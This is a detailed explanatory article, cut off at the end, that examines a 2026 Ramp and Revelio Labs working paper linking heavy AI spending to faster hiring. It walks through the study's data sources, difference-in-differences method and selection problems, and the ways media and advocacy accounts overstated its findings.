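# The 2026 Ramp and Revelio Labs study of AI spending and hiring

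## What did the report claim, and who produced it?

In early July 2026, business and technology news sites reported that companies that adopt artificial intelligence end up with more employees. TechRadar published one such story, *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, on 3 July. The stories were based on a single working paper. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) compared AI spending records for 21,559 US firms with monthly estimates of how many people those firms employed, from January 2021 to February 2026.

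Ara Kharazian is lead economist at Ramp, a payments company, and Ryan Stevens is its director of applied science. Lisa Simon is chief economist at Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. They released the Ramp-Revelio study on 30 June 2026. Its main finding was that, over the two years after they began paying for AI, firms in the top third by AI spending per employee ("high-intensity adopters") had on average about 10% more staff than similar firms that adopted AI later. The study found no detectable change among the other two thirds ("low-intensity adopters").

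The 10% figure describes only the 1,664 firms that bought AI most heavily. Of the 21,559 firms in the sample, 15,926 never bought AI regularly.

### The two companies and their stake

Ramp sells businesses corporate cards, bill payment and software to keep track of both, and the AI purchases in the study were made through its own product. Dunham (2026) called Ramp an "AI finance platform" in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, an article for human resources managers. Revelio Labs sells data on who works where, assembled from public online professional profiles. Four weeks after the paper came out, Revelio Labs launched a monthly tracker of AI's effects on employment, and its chief executive discussed the launch on CNBC, according to the company's *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026). A widely quoted paper advertises both companies' data, and Ramp benefits from good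 news about AI spending because it handles the payments.

That does not make the figures wrong, and both companies have also published less cheerful findings. Stevens had earlier used Ramp's records to show that firms that relied on online freelancers cut that spending while adopting AI more intensively than other firms. The first release of Revelio's tracker also found that AI-adopting companies were growing faster than the rest, but it reported falling demand for some occupations highly exposed to AI, particularly for junior workers, according to Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work*.

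The commercial interest matters more for the emphasis and advice than for the calculations. In *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, sent to his newsletter's subscribers on the day of release, Kharazian (2026) told business owners who had tried AI and seen no gains to "keep at it". A firm that follows this advice spends more on AI, some of it through Ramp. The two companies also own the underlying records, so an outside economist cannot simply download them and rerun the analysis.

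The study has not yet been through journal review, in which independent referees can demand changes or recommend rejection. It is a working paper, a form in which economists routinely share research before review because refereeing can take years and the subject may change in the meantime. Many working papers appear in series run by universities or research institutes, but this one appeared in Ramp's own. EconPapers' *Ramp Economics Lab Working Papers* (2026), a catalogue page from July, lists it as the only paper in a series that Kharazian maintains. The authors thank ten people for feedback, including the economists Nick Bloom and Martha Gimbel, but authors can ignore colleagues' comments more freely than referees'. Kharazian told his subscribers that the work "is not final" and that he would update the results as more data arrived.

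### What exposure scores leave out

Economists have had good records of employment but poor records of which employers use AI, a gap the authors wanted to fill. Researchers could follow earlier technologies through machinery purchases, but subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access to AI models barely appear in the standard economic data sets. So most studies started from the occupation instead of the firm.

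The usual tool is an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. To build one, researchers list the tasks in each occupation, rate whether a language model could perform each task, and add up the ratings. One widely used set of ratings came from the language model GPT-4. Researchers then compare employment trends in the most and least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, using payroll records covering millions of US workers. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Theirs is the best-known study of this kind, and most coverage of the Ramp-Revelio study contrasts the two.

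An exposure score is assigned to a job title, which limits what it can show about firms. For example, two insurance brokers might each have forty employees, with the same number of claims clerks, salespeople and programmers on the same pay. One has bought coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision) and rebuilt its claims handling around a language model, while the other has bought no AI. Both get the same score because they employ people in the same occupations. If the first then hires five people and the second lets five go, a researcher who has only the scores cannot connect the difference to AI.

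The scores also differ between measures. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of seven exposure measures in which computer programmers rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. They also cite research by the AI company Anthropic on how people use its model Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory handle 94% of tasks, but the researchers observed meaningful use in only 33%. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) likewise describes exposure as "a potential rather than realized automation".

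Payment records close part of this gap by showing the month in which a firm began to pay for AI and how much it paid. The authors believe theirs is the first paper to join such records to workforce data at scale. In his newsletter, Kharazian described earlier research as a mixture of "guesses, surveys, AI exposure scores, and self-interested punditry". That undersells exposure scores, which, unlike invoices, cover workers at every employer, including those that buy no AI. According to Revelio's tracker, firms are cutting back hiring in exposed occupations whether or not they have deployed AI tools. A study that dates AI's arrival from a firm's first regular payments would miss a firm that stopped recruiting in anticipation of AI.

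Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a promising way to get closer to cause and effect. They also list difficulties with this approach, the first of which is that firms choose whether to adopt AI.

### Firms that buy AI were already different

Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring, a problem economists call selection. A start-up that has just raised money will probably hire people and buy AI tools in the same year, and it would have hired most of those people without the tools. Anyone who compares it with a family-run wholesaler that buys no AI may wrongly credit AI with the start-up's growth. In the study, the typical adopter's headcount grew by 6.0% in the year before it took up AI, while the typical never-adopter's grew by 1.6% over a comparable year. Venture capital funds had backed 34% of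 the adopters and 9.5% of the never-adopters. Kharazian and colleagues call adopters "highly selected", and for this reason their preferred comparison is with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

The authors write in their introduction that AI adoption "is associated with hiring growth", which leaves open whether one causes the other. They make a bolder claim at the end of the abstract, that the results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss". Those predictions were about the whole economy, while the study follows individual firms, and jobs can grow at one firm while they disappear at its competitors. In the conclusion, the authors advise young people choosing between otherwise similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, and they tell readers to "be skeptical" when chief executives blame layoffs on AI.

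The title of Kharazian's newsletter made a stronger claim than anything in the paper. He softened it in the subtitle ("At least not in the overall sense, no promises on your specific job"), but a comparison between firms is weakest as evidence about the overall effect on jobs. His first takeaway also attached the 10.2% figure to "firms that adopt AI" before adding that heavy spenders accounted for all of the gain, whereas in the paper 10.2% is the estimate for heavy spenders alone. Ramp's website published nearly the same letter under a milder title, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*.

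Journalists differed in how cautiously they reported the finding. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* stayed closest to the paper. Dunham's subheading was that AI adoption "may be driving hiring growth", and O'Bannon (2026) was similarly cautious in *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI*, written for accountants. Others dropped the hedge. TechRadar ran a subheading that AI adoption "is causing companies to hire more workers", and Wood (2026), in *AI Isn't Killing Jobs*, wrote of a "hiring boom" on the afternoon of the release. The full headline of Kerravala (2026), *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*, described AI spending as "creating jobs, not killing them". Kerravala disclosed that the study had been sent to several outlets, including his own. He used the result to advise IT managers to budget for several years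 of AI, stop running pilots, and advertise the firm's AI use to recruits.

Accounts of the study also changed its findings in two smaller ways. The 10% is a gap between heavy adopters and firms that had not yet adopted AI, but most articles presented it as growth, saying that heavy adopters "grew headcount by 10%". Heavy adopters could show the same gap with flat headcount if the comparison firms had shrunk. The authors also use the growth wording, so the reporters aren't solely to blame. The study also found about 12% more entry-level staff at heavy adopters, which Kharazian's letter, Wood and Dunham all described as a 12% rise in entry-level hiring. A firm's junior headcount can also rise because fewer juniors leave.

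Accounts of the study most often left out its caveat about industry. Only one sector showed a statistically significant gain among heavy adopters, the Information sector, which includes many software, internet and media firms. The abstract mentions this concentration, but Kharazian's letter omits it, despite having a section on how unevenly the gains fall. TechRadar, Kerravala and Big Technology also left it out. Wood included it, though under the boldest headline of the group. Dunham included it too, but described the research as covering only white-collar workers, whereas the paper states only that its sample probably leans towards knowledge work. Big Technology did report that even the heavy adopters spent only $33.67 per employee per month, and that many of them were start-ups or venture-backed firms under pressure to grow.

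NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies that campaigns against state regulation of AI, brought the study into politics. Its article *The Companies Betting Biggest on AI Are Hiring the Most* cites the study against proposals in state legislatures that would make employers give notice of AI-related layoffs or restrict the use of algorithms to manage staff. NetChoice was in some respects more careful than several of the journalists. It told readers that adopters were already larger and growing faster, that the researchers had therefore compared early adopters with later ones, and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. It did not mention the Information sector, and it wrongly reported that firms spending a couple of dollars per employee "looked no different from firms that never adopted". In the paper, those light spenders had about 6.5% more staff than never-adopters, though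 the researchers put little weight on that gap because the two groups were already growing apart before adoption. Light spenders did resemble firms that later became light spenders but had not yet started.

Accounts further from the source were less accurate. *拥抱AI企业招聘增10% 入门级岗位机会增多* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, said that heavy users spent over $100 per employee per month, three times the real average, and that light users cut staff. In the paper, $100 a month is the minimum an entire firm must spend to count as an adopter. *True or False*, a sceptical account from the AI education company SmarterX, described the heavy adopters as larger firms. Adopters as a whole are larger on average, but the heavy ones averaged 27 employees before adoption, against 104 at firms that never adopted. SmarterX also reported that people on the social network X who doubt that AI destroys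 jobs shared the study as a "narrative violation".

Later accounts were more measured. In *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, an August article in *Fortune*, Herrera (2026) noted that the most intense adopters were smaller companies that might have been growing anyway. Herrera also quoted Erik Brynjolfsson's reply that adopters can gain staff by taking business from firms that do not adopt. In October, Palihapitiya (2026), in *What AI spend does to headcount*, an investor's newsletter, correctly described the comparison as one between heavy spenders and "similar firms that adopted later". Kharazian told *Fortune* that Ramp had found no job gains and no broad job loss outside the heavy-spending, fast-growing group, which was a narrower claim than the title of his June newsletter.

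## How did the study identify heavy AI users, count their workers and choose a comparison?

Kharazian and colleagues used Ramp's payment records and Revelio's monthly headcount estimates to work out when a firm had taken up AI, how heavily it used AI, and how its headcount would have changed without it. They had to infer the last of these from other firms because it can't be observed.

### Finding AI in the payment records

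Ramp's card and bill-payment records list the date, amount and seller of each purchase, often with a description from the receipt or invoice. Ramp reports in a guide to its data that invoices account for most of the money. Invoices matter because a firm is presumably more likely to pay for a large AI contract by invoice than by card.

The authors counted seven kinds of purchase as AI:

- large language models
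- rented graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models
- services that run a model on the customer's behalf
- coding agents
- API tokens, the units in which AI companies meter pay-as-you-go access to their models
- image and video generators
- AI search and research software

The list has no category for AI features inside ordinary business software, so an accounting firm may use an AI assistant in its tax program every day without buying anything on the list. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, a later analysis of its customers' spending, describes a similar set of vendors as "fairly narrow".

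Some AI use does not appear in Ramp's records. Employees may use free chatbots or pay for AI from personal accounts, and a firm may pay its AI vendor from a bank account not connected to Ramp. Ramp acknowledges the free tools and personal accounts in the notes to its AI Index, a monthly measure of how many of its customers pay for AI, and concludes that the index probably understates adoption.

These gaps can also shift the recorded date of adoption. A firm that used free tools throughout 2023 and bought its first subscriptions in 2024 enters the study as a 2024 adopter. Some comparison firms may also already use AI. Unrecorded adoption among comparison firms pulls an estimate towards zero, as Raymond and Dillon (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of firms that bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. If that happened in the Ramp and Revelio Labs study,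 the true difference between AI users and non-users is larger than it found.

### Matching and filtering the firms

To pair each firm's AI spending with its own headcount, the authors matched Ramp customers to Revelio companies with exactly the same web domain. When several Revelio companies shared a domain, as a parent and its subsidiaries might, the authors chose one based on name similarity and size. They also made sure that no company in either dataset was matched more than once.

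By default, Revelio counts an acquired company's workers as the buyer's throughout its data, even in the years before the purchase. Revelio Labs' *FAQs* gives the example of the grocery chain Whole Foods, whose staff count as Amazon's from 2008, although Amazon bought the chain in 2017. This prevents a takeover from looking like a burst of hiring. But if the study used this default, some firms' headcounts include people who at the time worked for a separate company with its own AI budget.

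The combined data end four months before the paper came out. People take time to update their online profiles, so the most recent headcounts are the least reliable and the authors left them out.

To limit the sample to firms that used Ramp substantially, they also required each firm to have spent at least $5,000 a month through Ramp, on anything, for six months in a row. The firm then stayed qualified, but they used only the months in which it spent at least $5,000 and had at least five workers by Revelio's estimate. A qualified firm that spent $4,000 in August and $6,000 in September would be left out of the data for August and included again in September. A firm that collapsed or moved to another payments company would drop out permanently, which may affect the results.

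The authors labeled an adopter as a heavy or light user only if it met two further conditions. It had to adopt AI at least three months after it first qualified, and the data had to cover the two months after adoption. The data end in February 2026, so a firm had to adopt AI by December 2025 to be labeled. For example, a firm that joined Ramp in January 2023 and spent $8,000 a month from the start would qualify in June, so it could be labeled only if it adopted AI in September or later. The main analysis excludes firms that were already buying AI when they joined Ramp, because the authors could not tell when those firms had started.

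### Dating adoption and measuring its intensity

The study counts a firm as an adopter if it paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three consecutive months, and dates adoption to the first month of the earliest such run. For example, a firm that pays $400 in April, nothing in May, and $150 a month from June through August becomes an adopter in June. The April purchase does not count because the authors wanted to exclude employees' one-off experiments. A firm remains an adopter for the rest of the study, even if it cancels every subscription.

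The rule classes some firms that pay for AI as "never-adopters", including one that spends $90 a month for years and one that spends thousands of dollars every other month.

The authors then measured how intensively each adopter had started. They added up its AI spending in the adoption month and the next two months, and divided by three times its headcount in the month before adoption:

AI spending per employee per month = (AI₀ + AI₁ + AI₂) / (3 × H₋₁)

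AI₀, AI₁ and AI₂ are AI spending in each of the three months, and H₋₁ is the earlier headcount. A 20-person firm that pays $600 a month for AI spends $1,800 over the three months. Dividing that by 60 (20 employees times three months) gives $30 per employee per month. A 200-person firm with the same bill spends $3 per employee per month.

The authors ranked the adopters by this score, then put the top third in the high-intensity group and the rest in the low-intensity group. The labels are relative, so a firm that counted as heavy here might not in a sample of bigger spenders.

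The authors chose AI spending per employee after trying several other measures, including total AI spending, AI's share of all spending and the number of AI vendors a firm used. They preferred it partly because firms with high scores tended to buy coding agents and API access instead of only chat subscriptions. Kharazian told his subscribers that he wanted to capture these firms, though he conceded that the measure was "not necessarily the ideal way to describe great AI adoption".

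Using only the first three months also prevents a firm's later success from affecting its label. If the study had ranked firms by their AI spending after two years, the firms that had prospered could have afforded more AI and filled the top group. Heavy AI use would then have been associated with growth even if the tools did nothing. Early spending correlated closely with spending two years later, so little information was lost. The study used headcount from before adoption for a similar reason. If the 20-person firm hired ten people right after buying AI, dividing by its new headcount would cut its score from $30 to $20 simply because it had grown.

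The score measures how much a firm pays for AI, not how much its staff use it. A firm with fifty subscriptions that nobody opens gets the same score as one whose staff use them all day. A firm also stays in the low-intensity group if it starts with a small pilot and spends ten times as much by the end of the year.

The heavy adopters started at $33.67 per employee per month. That is about twice the $15.70 that the median firm paying for AI through Ramp spent in September 2026, and far below the $813.43 that the median firm in the top tenth spent. So most of what the study can show about "heavy" use concerns firms whose initial spending was small by current standards.

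### Counting workers from online profiles

Revelio starts with public profiles on networking sites such as LinkedIn, where people list their employers, job titles and dates of employment. For each month, it counts everyone who lists a given firm as their employer. This raw headcount is too low, because not everyone has a profile, and it is often out of date.

Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains how the company estimates headcounts from online profiles, which not every worker has. A model first links the different names people use for one employer, such as "BofA" and "Bank of America". Revelio then gives more weight to people whose occupation and location make them less likely to have a profile. If 90% of engineers in a country have one, each engineer counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 people. If only 25% of nurses have one, each nurse counts as four, so a clinic with five nurses online would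 have an estimated headcount of 20.

Revelio uses another model to correct for late profile updates. People can take months to change their profile after switching jobs, and those who have lost a job are especially slow. Revelio compares old snapshots of a firm's workforce with later profile data for the same months, and uses the pattern to predict arrivals and departures that people have not yet reported.

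Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes further steps the company takes to produce its national employment figures. Revelio removes fake accounts, which it detects from signs such as too few connections for a supposedly senior person, and merges duplicate profiles. It also compares its count for each listed company with the workforce reported in that company's annual report, and scales the count to fit. Revelio can't make that check for a 27-person start-up, which files no such report.

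Because of the weights, the study contains fractions of people. The median never-adopter, for example, had 26.8 workers. The weights can also make the estimate for a small firm rough. If one more nurse at the clinic creates a profile, the clinic's estimated headcount rises from 20 to 24, although nobody has joined. At the software company, one new engineer's profile adds about 5% to the estimate. The study's main result is a difference of about 10%, so for a single small firm the noise can easily be as large as the effect.

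Averaging over hundreds of firms removes most of this noise, unless the errors differ between adopters and comparison firms. For example, recruits at a fast-growing start-up may announce their new job within days, while people laid off elsewhere may leave the old one on their profile for months. Revelio would then record the start-up's gains sooner than the other firm's losses. Its model corrects for typical delays, but staff at one firm may update their profiles much faster than staff at another. The weights also don't help if a firm begins to recruit people who are more likely to use LinkedIn than others in the same occupation. Both problems may be small, but the authors do not test for either.

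Revelio's company headcounts also include contingent workers, such as contractors and temporary staff, whom firms leave out of their annual reports. A firm that gives a long-standing contractor a permanent job may therefore show no change in the data.

At the national level, the profile data match government figures reasonably well. Revelio Labs compared its monthly changes in US employment with those in the government's survey of employers and found a correlation of 0.74 in one calculation and 0.80 in another, where 1 would mean that the two always moved in proportion. The government's surveys of employers and of households had a correlation of only 0.31 with each other. But sources can disagree sharply in any one month. According to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026), Revelio estimated a gain of 60,000 US jobs in September 2025, while the payroll company ADP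 reported a loss of 32,000.

National totals can be accurate even when figures for individual firms are not, because errors at thousands of employers can cancel out. The profiles also under-represent smaller companies. Other researchers have used Revelio's firm-level data, but often for much larger employers. Raymond and Dillon, for example, used them for multinational firms averaging about 8,000 employees, where a few missing profiles barely change the count.

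Revelio also uses job title, career history and age to estimate each worker's seniority on a seven-level scale. The study treats the lowest two levels as entry-level, which is a fairly broad definition.

### How the sample compares with American business

Of the 21,559 firms in the final sample, 5,633 (26%) adopted AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so an owner who drafted one letter with a free chatbot could answer yes. The study's rule is far stricter, so it should have found a lower rate than the Bureau did if its firms were like US businesses overall.

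Ramp's customers include dentists' offices, schools, churches and large companies such as Visa, and less than a tenth of its customers are software start-ups. But Ramp says its customers grow faster than the average US business and are more open to new technology, and that its typical customer is larger than most US firms. The study also excludes firms with fewer than five workers, less than 20% of which used AI, according to the Bureau.

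The two sources give similar figures for large firms. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The study's chart of adoption by size shows about 40% for such firms and 14% for firms with fewer than ten workers. (The paper's text gives slightly different numbers, 12% for the smallest firms and 41% to 43% for the largest.) Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of workers employed by firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that do. Bonney and colleagues, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), analysed the Bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

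Even within the same industry, the study's firms were more likely to use AI than other firms. In the Information sector, 54% of the study's firms had adopted AI by December 2025, compared with the Bureau's rate of 40% in May 2026. The figures were 44% and 34% in finance and insurance, and 22% and about 14% in retail.

The Census figure also has weaknesses. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which many owners may have taken to exclude office work. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the rate under this wording had risen by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, over a year, which implies that it had reached just under 10% of firms. The rate was about 18% at the end of 2025, after the Bureau had widened the question to any business function, and much of the jump probably came from the new wording. The response rate is also low.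 It was around 10% for one supplement on AI, according to a National Academies document, though that still meant about 117,000 businesses.

Ramp's own estimate of AI adoption is much higher than the study's 26%. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) gives Ramp's figure as 50.4% and the government's as 18.9%. By September 2026, Ramp's AI Index had reached 55.9%. The index counts any firm that pays any amount for AI that month. The study also excluded many firms that were already buying AI when they joined Ramp. When Ramp (2025) launched the index, it said it was "a fair criticism" that its customers were more likely than other firms to adopt AI.

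An unrepresentative adoption rate does little harm to the study itself, because the researchers only needed to know when particular firms spent money on AI and how much. However, a finding about fast-growing Ramp customers may not hold for a typical American business.

### Who the heavy and light adopters were

The authors describe each adopter as it was in the month before it adopted AI, and the never-adopters as they were in December 2024. The salaries are Revelio's estimates, not payroll figures.

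| | Never-adopters | Low-intensity adopters | High-intensity adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Mean headcount | 103.9 | 193.4 | 26.7 |
| Mean number of engineers | 20.6 | 52.8 | 7.7 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Mean salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 25.9% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
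| AI spending per employee per month | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Average months observed after adoption | none | 14.7 | 13.4 |

Adopters averaged 144 employees, more than never-adopters, but only because low-intensity adopters were so large. On average, high-intensity adopters had about a seventh as many employees as low-intensity ones, paid higher salaries, and were already growing faster before they bought AI.

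The study's definition of heavy use partly selects for small firms. Every adopter pays at least $100 a month, so a five-person adopter spends at least $20 per employee, about seven times the low-intensity average, and will almost certainly land in the high-intensity group. One employee's $170 monthly bill for a coding agent would bring that firm up to the high-intensity average, while a 500-person firm would have to spend nearly $17,000 a month to reach it.

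High-intensity adopters spent about twelve times as much per employee as low-intensity adopters, but the total bills in the two groups were probably much closer. Multiplying average headcount by average spending per employee gives roughly $540 a month for a low-intensity adopter and $900 for a high-intensity one. These estimates are rough, since the product of two averages can differ from the true average bill. High-intensity adopters probably spent more per employee mostly because they had fewer employees, so comparing heavy with light users also means, to a large extent, comparing small firms with large ones.

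The high-intensity group contains 30% of the adopters rather than a full third, presumably because some firms dropped out of the sample after the authors ranked them.

### Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later

Suppose that firm A adopts AI when it has 20 employees, and a year later it has 24. We can't attribute all four extra employees to AI, because firm A might have grown anyway. Firm B also starts with 20 employees but adopts AI a year later than firm A. In the year when only firm A has AI, firm B grows to 22. If firm A would have grown like firm B without AI, it would also have reached 22. It has 24, so the estimated effect is 24/22, or about 9% more staff.

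Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out because only the changes enter the calculation. The answer would have been the same if Firm B had grown from 200 employees to 220.

The study uses the natural logarithm of headcount to compare proportional changes in firms of different sizes. Firm A's log headcount rises by ln(24/20), or 0.182, and firm B's by ln(22/20), or 0.095, a difference of 0.087 log points. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power and subtracting 1 converts the difference to a percentage, about 9%. The same calculation converts the study's main estimate of 0.097 log points to 10.2%. Log points and percentages are nearly equal for small values, but the difference between them grows as the values get larger.

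When the authors count particular kinds of worker, such as engineers, they add one before taking the logarithm, because many small firms have no engineers and zero has no logarithm. This makes percentage changes less exact when the numbers are small. For example, a firm that goes from one engineer to two has doubled its engineers, but the calculation compares three with two and gives a rise of 50%.

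The real data are more complicated than the example because firms adopted AI in many different months from late 2022 onwards. Economists used to handle such cases with a single regression covering all firms and months. In that regression, a firm that adopted in 2023 can be part of the comparison for a firm that adopts in 2024. If AI is still adding to the earlier adopter's staff in 2024, the regression subtracts that growth from the later adopter's gain. The estimate can then be too low or even have the wrong sign.

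The authors instead use the method from Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), which splits the problem into many small comparisons. Each comparison measures the change in headcount up to one later month for firms that adopted in the same month. For example, to estimate the effect in July 2024 for heavy users that adopted in January 2024, the authors calculate how much these firms' log headcount changed between December 2023 and July 2024. They then subtract the change over the same months at heavy users that adopted in August 2024 or later. They repeat this for every adoption month and every later month, and average the results over the adoption month and the 24 months after it.

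That average gives early adopters more weight because they contribute more months. Callaway and Sant'Anna warn that such an average overstates the effect if the units that gain most are also the first to adopt. They suggest averaging within each adoption group first, so that a group's weight depends only on its size.

Firms leave the comparison group in the month they adopt AI, so the group shrinks over time. No firm that adopted AI after December 2025 has an intensity label, so the last month with any comparison firms is November 2025. An estimate for 24 months after adoption can therefore come only from firms that adopted by November 2023, and the study must compare them with firms that adopted more than two years later. The study follows heavy adopters for just over 13 months on average.

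### Why not use firms that never adopted?

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens left the 15,926 never-adopters out of their comparison group, although including them would have made it far larger. Researchers who compare with every unit not yet affected usually include those that never will be. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (2021)*, a survey of such methods, notes that a larger comparison group may give more precise estimates. The researchers gave up that advantage because of selection. Adopters were already growing faster than never-adopters, so a comparison between the two would have made that existing growth look like an effect of AI.

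Firms that adopted AI later were more like the earlier adopters, and the two groups' average headcounts stayed close over the year before adoption. The authors also compared only firms with the same intensity label, so a small start-up that spends heavily on AI was compared with future heavy spenders, not with a large manufacturer that has a few subscriptions. They adjusted for broad industry sector too, because AI adoption was concentrated in a few sectors that might have grown at different rates anyway. Further controls for growth and other firm characteristics did little to bring the groups closer together before adoption, so the final version leaves them out.

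All of this rests on the assumption of parallel trends. In words, heavy users that adopted in a given month would, without AI, have had the same average proportional growth as heavy users in the same sector that adopted later. The same must hold among light users. In symbols:

E( Y⁰(t) − Y⁰(g−1) | adopted in month g ) = E( Y⁰(t) − Y⁰(g−1) | adopted after month t )

E is the average across firms. Y⁰(t) is the log headcount a firm would have in month t if it had not adopted AI by then, and g−1 is the last month before the first group adopted. Both sides cover firms with the same intensity label in the same sector. The right-hand side can be observed because those firms had not yet adopted AI, but the left-hand side cannot, because those firms had. Callaway and Sant'Anna therefore call the assumption "fundamentally untestable".

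The assumption can hold even when firms choose when to adopt AI, depending on their reasons. If a firm buys AI because it expects the tools to help it grow, its growth without AI could still have matched the comparison firms'. But if it buys AI because it has just won a big contract and is about to expand anyway, it would have outgrown the comparison firms without AI, and the study's estimate would wrongly include that extra growth as an effect of AI.

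Researchers can at least check whether the groups moved together before adoption. The authors use the month before adoption as the base and estimate the gap between the groups in each of the 11 months before it. They flag a month if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which means chance alone would not readily explain the gap. Even if the groups were alike, they would flag about one month in twenty by chance, or an average of roughly half a flag over 11 months.

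All 11 months were flagged for light users, and 8 for heavy users, when the study compared them with firms that never adopted AI. Comparing them with firms that had not yet adopted it reduced the count to zero for light users but only to three for heavy users, the group behind the headline result.

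## How much did heavy AI users grow, and when?

Over the two years after adoption, heavy adopters' headcount was on average 0.097 log points, or 10.2%, higher than if it had changed in step with headcount at similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. The standard error is 0.022 log points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 15%. Kharazian and colleagues therefore have good evidence of a gap, but the interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that heavy adopters grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

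The estimate for light adopters is −0.006 log points, with a standard error of 0.016 and an interval of −3.7% to +2.6%. The change is not statistically significant, but the interval is narrow enough to rule out an average gain as large as the heavy adopters'. The two groups' estimates differ by 0.103 log points, almost four times the standard error of that difference (about 0.027, if the errors in the two estimates are independent), so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference this large.

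### What the 10% measures

The 10% is a gap between two groups of firms, so a heavy adopter's own growth can be quite different. Suppose a firm has 27 employees, the average for heavy adopters, and without AI would have grown 9% over the next year, to 29.4 employees. That is about as much as the typical heavy adopter grew in the year before it adopted. If the firm ends up 10.2% above 29.4, it has 32.4 employees and has grown 20%.

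The 10% is the average gap over the adoption month and the 24 months after it, including the first few months, when there was hardly any gap. The estimate for month 24 alone is 57%.

The average heavy adopter had 26.7 employees before adoption, so 10.2% is only 2.7 workers, with an interval of about 1.5 to 4. For a ten-person firm, it is about one worker.

The calculation also weights all firms equally, so a six-person start-up that doubles its headcount counts as much as a 300-person company that does the same. The heavy adopters' combined workforce may therefore have grown by more or less than 10% relative to the comparison firms.

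Kerravala got the comparison right, describing it as one with "otherwise similar firms that had not yet adopted".

### How the gap grew month by month

TechRadar's "eventually" comes from the estimates for individual months, six of which Kharazian and colleagues give in the text. The last column below applies each estimate to a firm with 26.7 employees.

| Months after adoption | Gap in log points | Gap in percent | Extra workers |
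|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 2.0% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.071 | 7.4% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.188 | 21% | 5.5 |
| 18 | 0.277 | 32% | 8.5 |
| 24 | 0.452 | 57% | 15.3 |

The authors find that heavy adopters began to grow noticeably faster than firms that had not yet adopted roughly 6 to 12 months after adoption. Heavy adopters were typically already growing at about 9% a year before they bought AI, and nothing in the results suggests that they stopped hiring for the first six months afterwards. Kharazian nevertheless wrote in his newsletter that firms "don't increase their headcount" until 6 to 12 months after adoption, and Dunham told HR managers much the same. Kharazian described the finding more accurately in his interview with Dunham, where he said that adopters' growth "accelerates" relative to firms that have not adopted.

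Between months 3 and 18, the gap widened by about 0.015 to 0.02 log points a month. Over a year, that adds up to headcount growth of roughly 20% beyond that of the comparison firms. This is a very large effect for the amount spent. At the heavy adopters' average rate of $33.67 per employee per month, a 27-person firm initially spends about $11,000 a year on AI. On these estimates, a year after adoption it has five or six more workers than it otherwise would, and they would cost nearly $700,000 a year at the group's average salary. Kharazian says AI spending rose after the first three months, but it would have to rise a great deal to approach that payroll cost.

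The later figures are much less reliable than the early ones, and the authors warn that confidence intervals widen as fewer firms remain. The estimate for month 6 can draw on firms that adopted AI as late as May 2025, but the estimate for month 24 can draw only on those that had adopted it by November 2023. For firms that adopted in November 2023, the only heavy adopters that had not yet adopted AI 24 months later are those that did so in December 2025.

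The firms behind the estimates change from month to month. *Aggregations*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, warns that only early adopters contribute to estimates long after adoption, so a trend "can be composition, not dynamics". Suppose half of the firms adopted AI in 2023 and soon had 30% more staff than the comparison firms. The other half adopted it in 2025 and soon had 10% more, and neither gap changed after that. The average gap is 20% six months after adoption but 30% at 24 months, because only the 2023 adopters have used AI for that long. Callaway and Sant'Anna give a more extreme example, in which the effect shrinks over time in every group and the average still rises.

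A changing mix of firms cannot explain the whole rise in the Ramp-Revelio study. The method sets the gap to zero in the month before adoption for every group, so if the 2023 adopters were 57% ahead after two years, they gained that lead during those two years. The mix matters more for predicting how later adopters will grow, because firms that bought AI heavily within about a year of ChatGPT's release were unusual. A firm that adopted in 2025 may be pulling ahead much more slowly.

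A standard check for this is to redo the path using only firms that can be followed for the whole period. *Aggregations* recommends publishing that version alongside the ordinary one if the shape changes. Kharazian and colleagues do not report this check. Even a version covering only the first 12 months would help, since it could include every firm that adopted by November 2024.

### Why the average is 10% when the path reaches 57%

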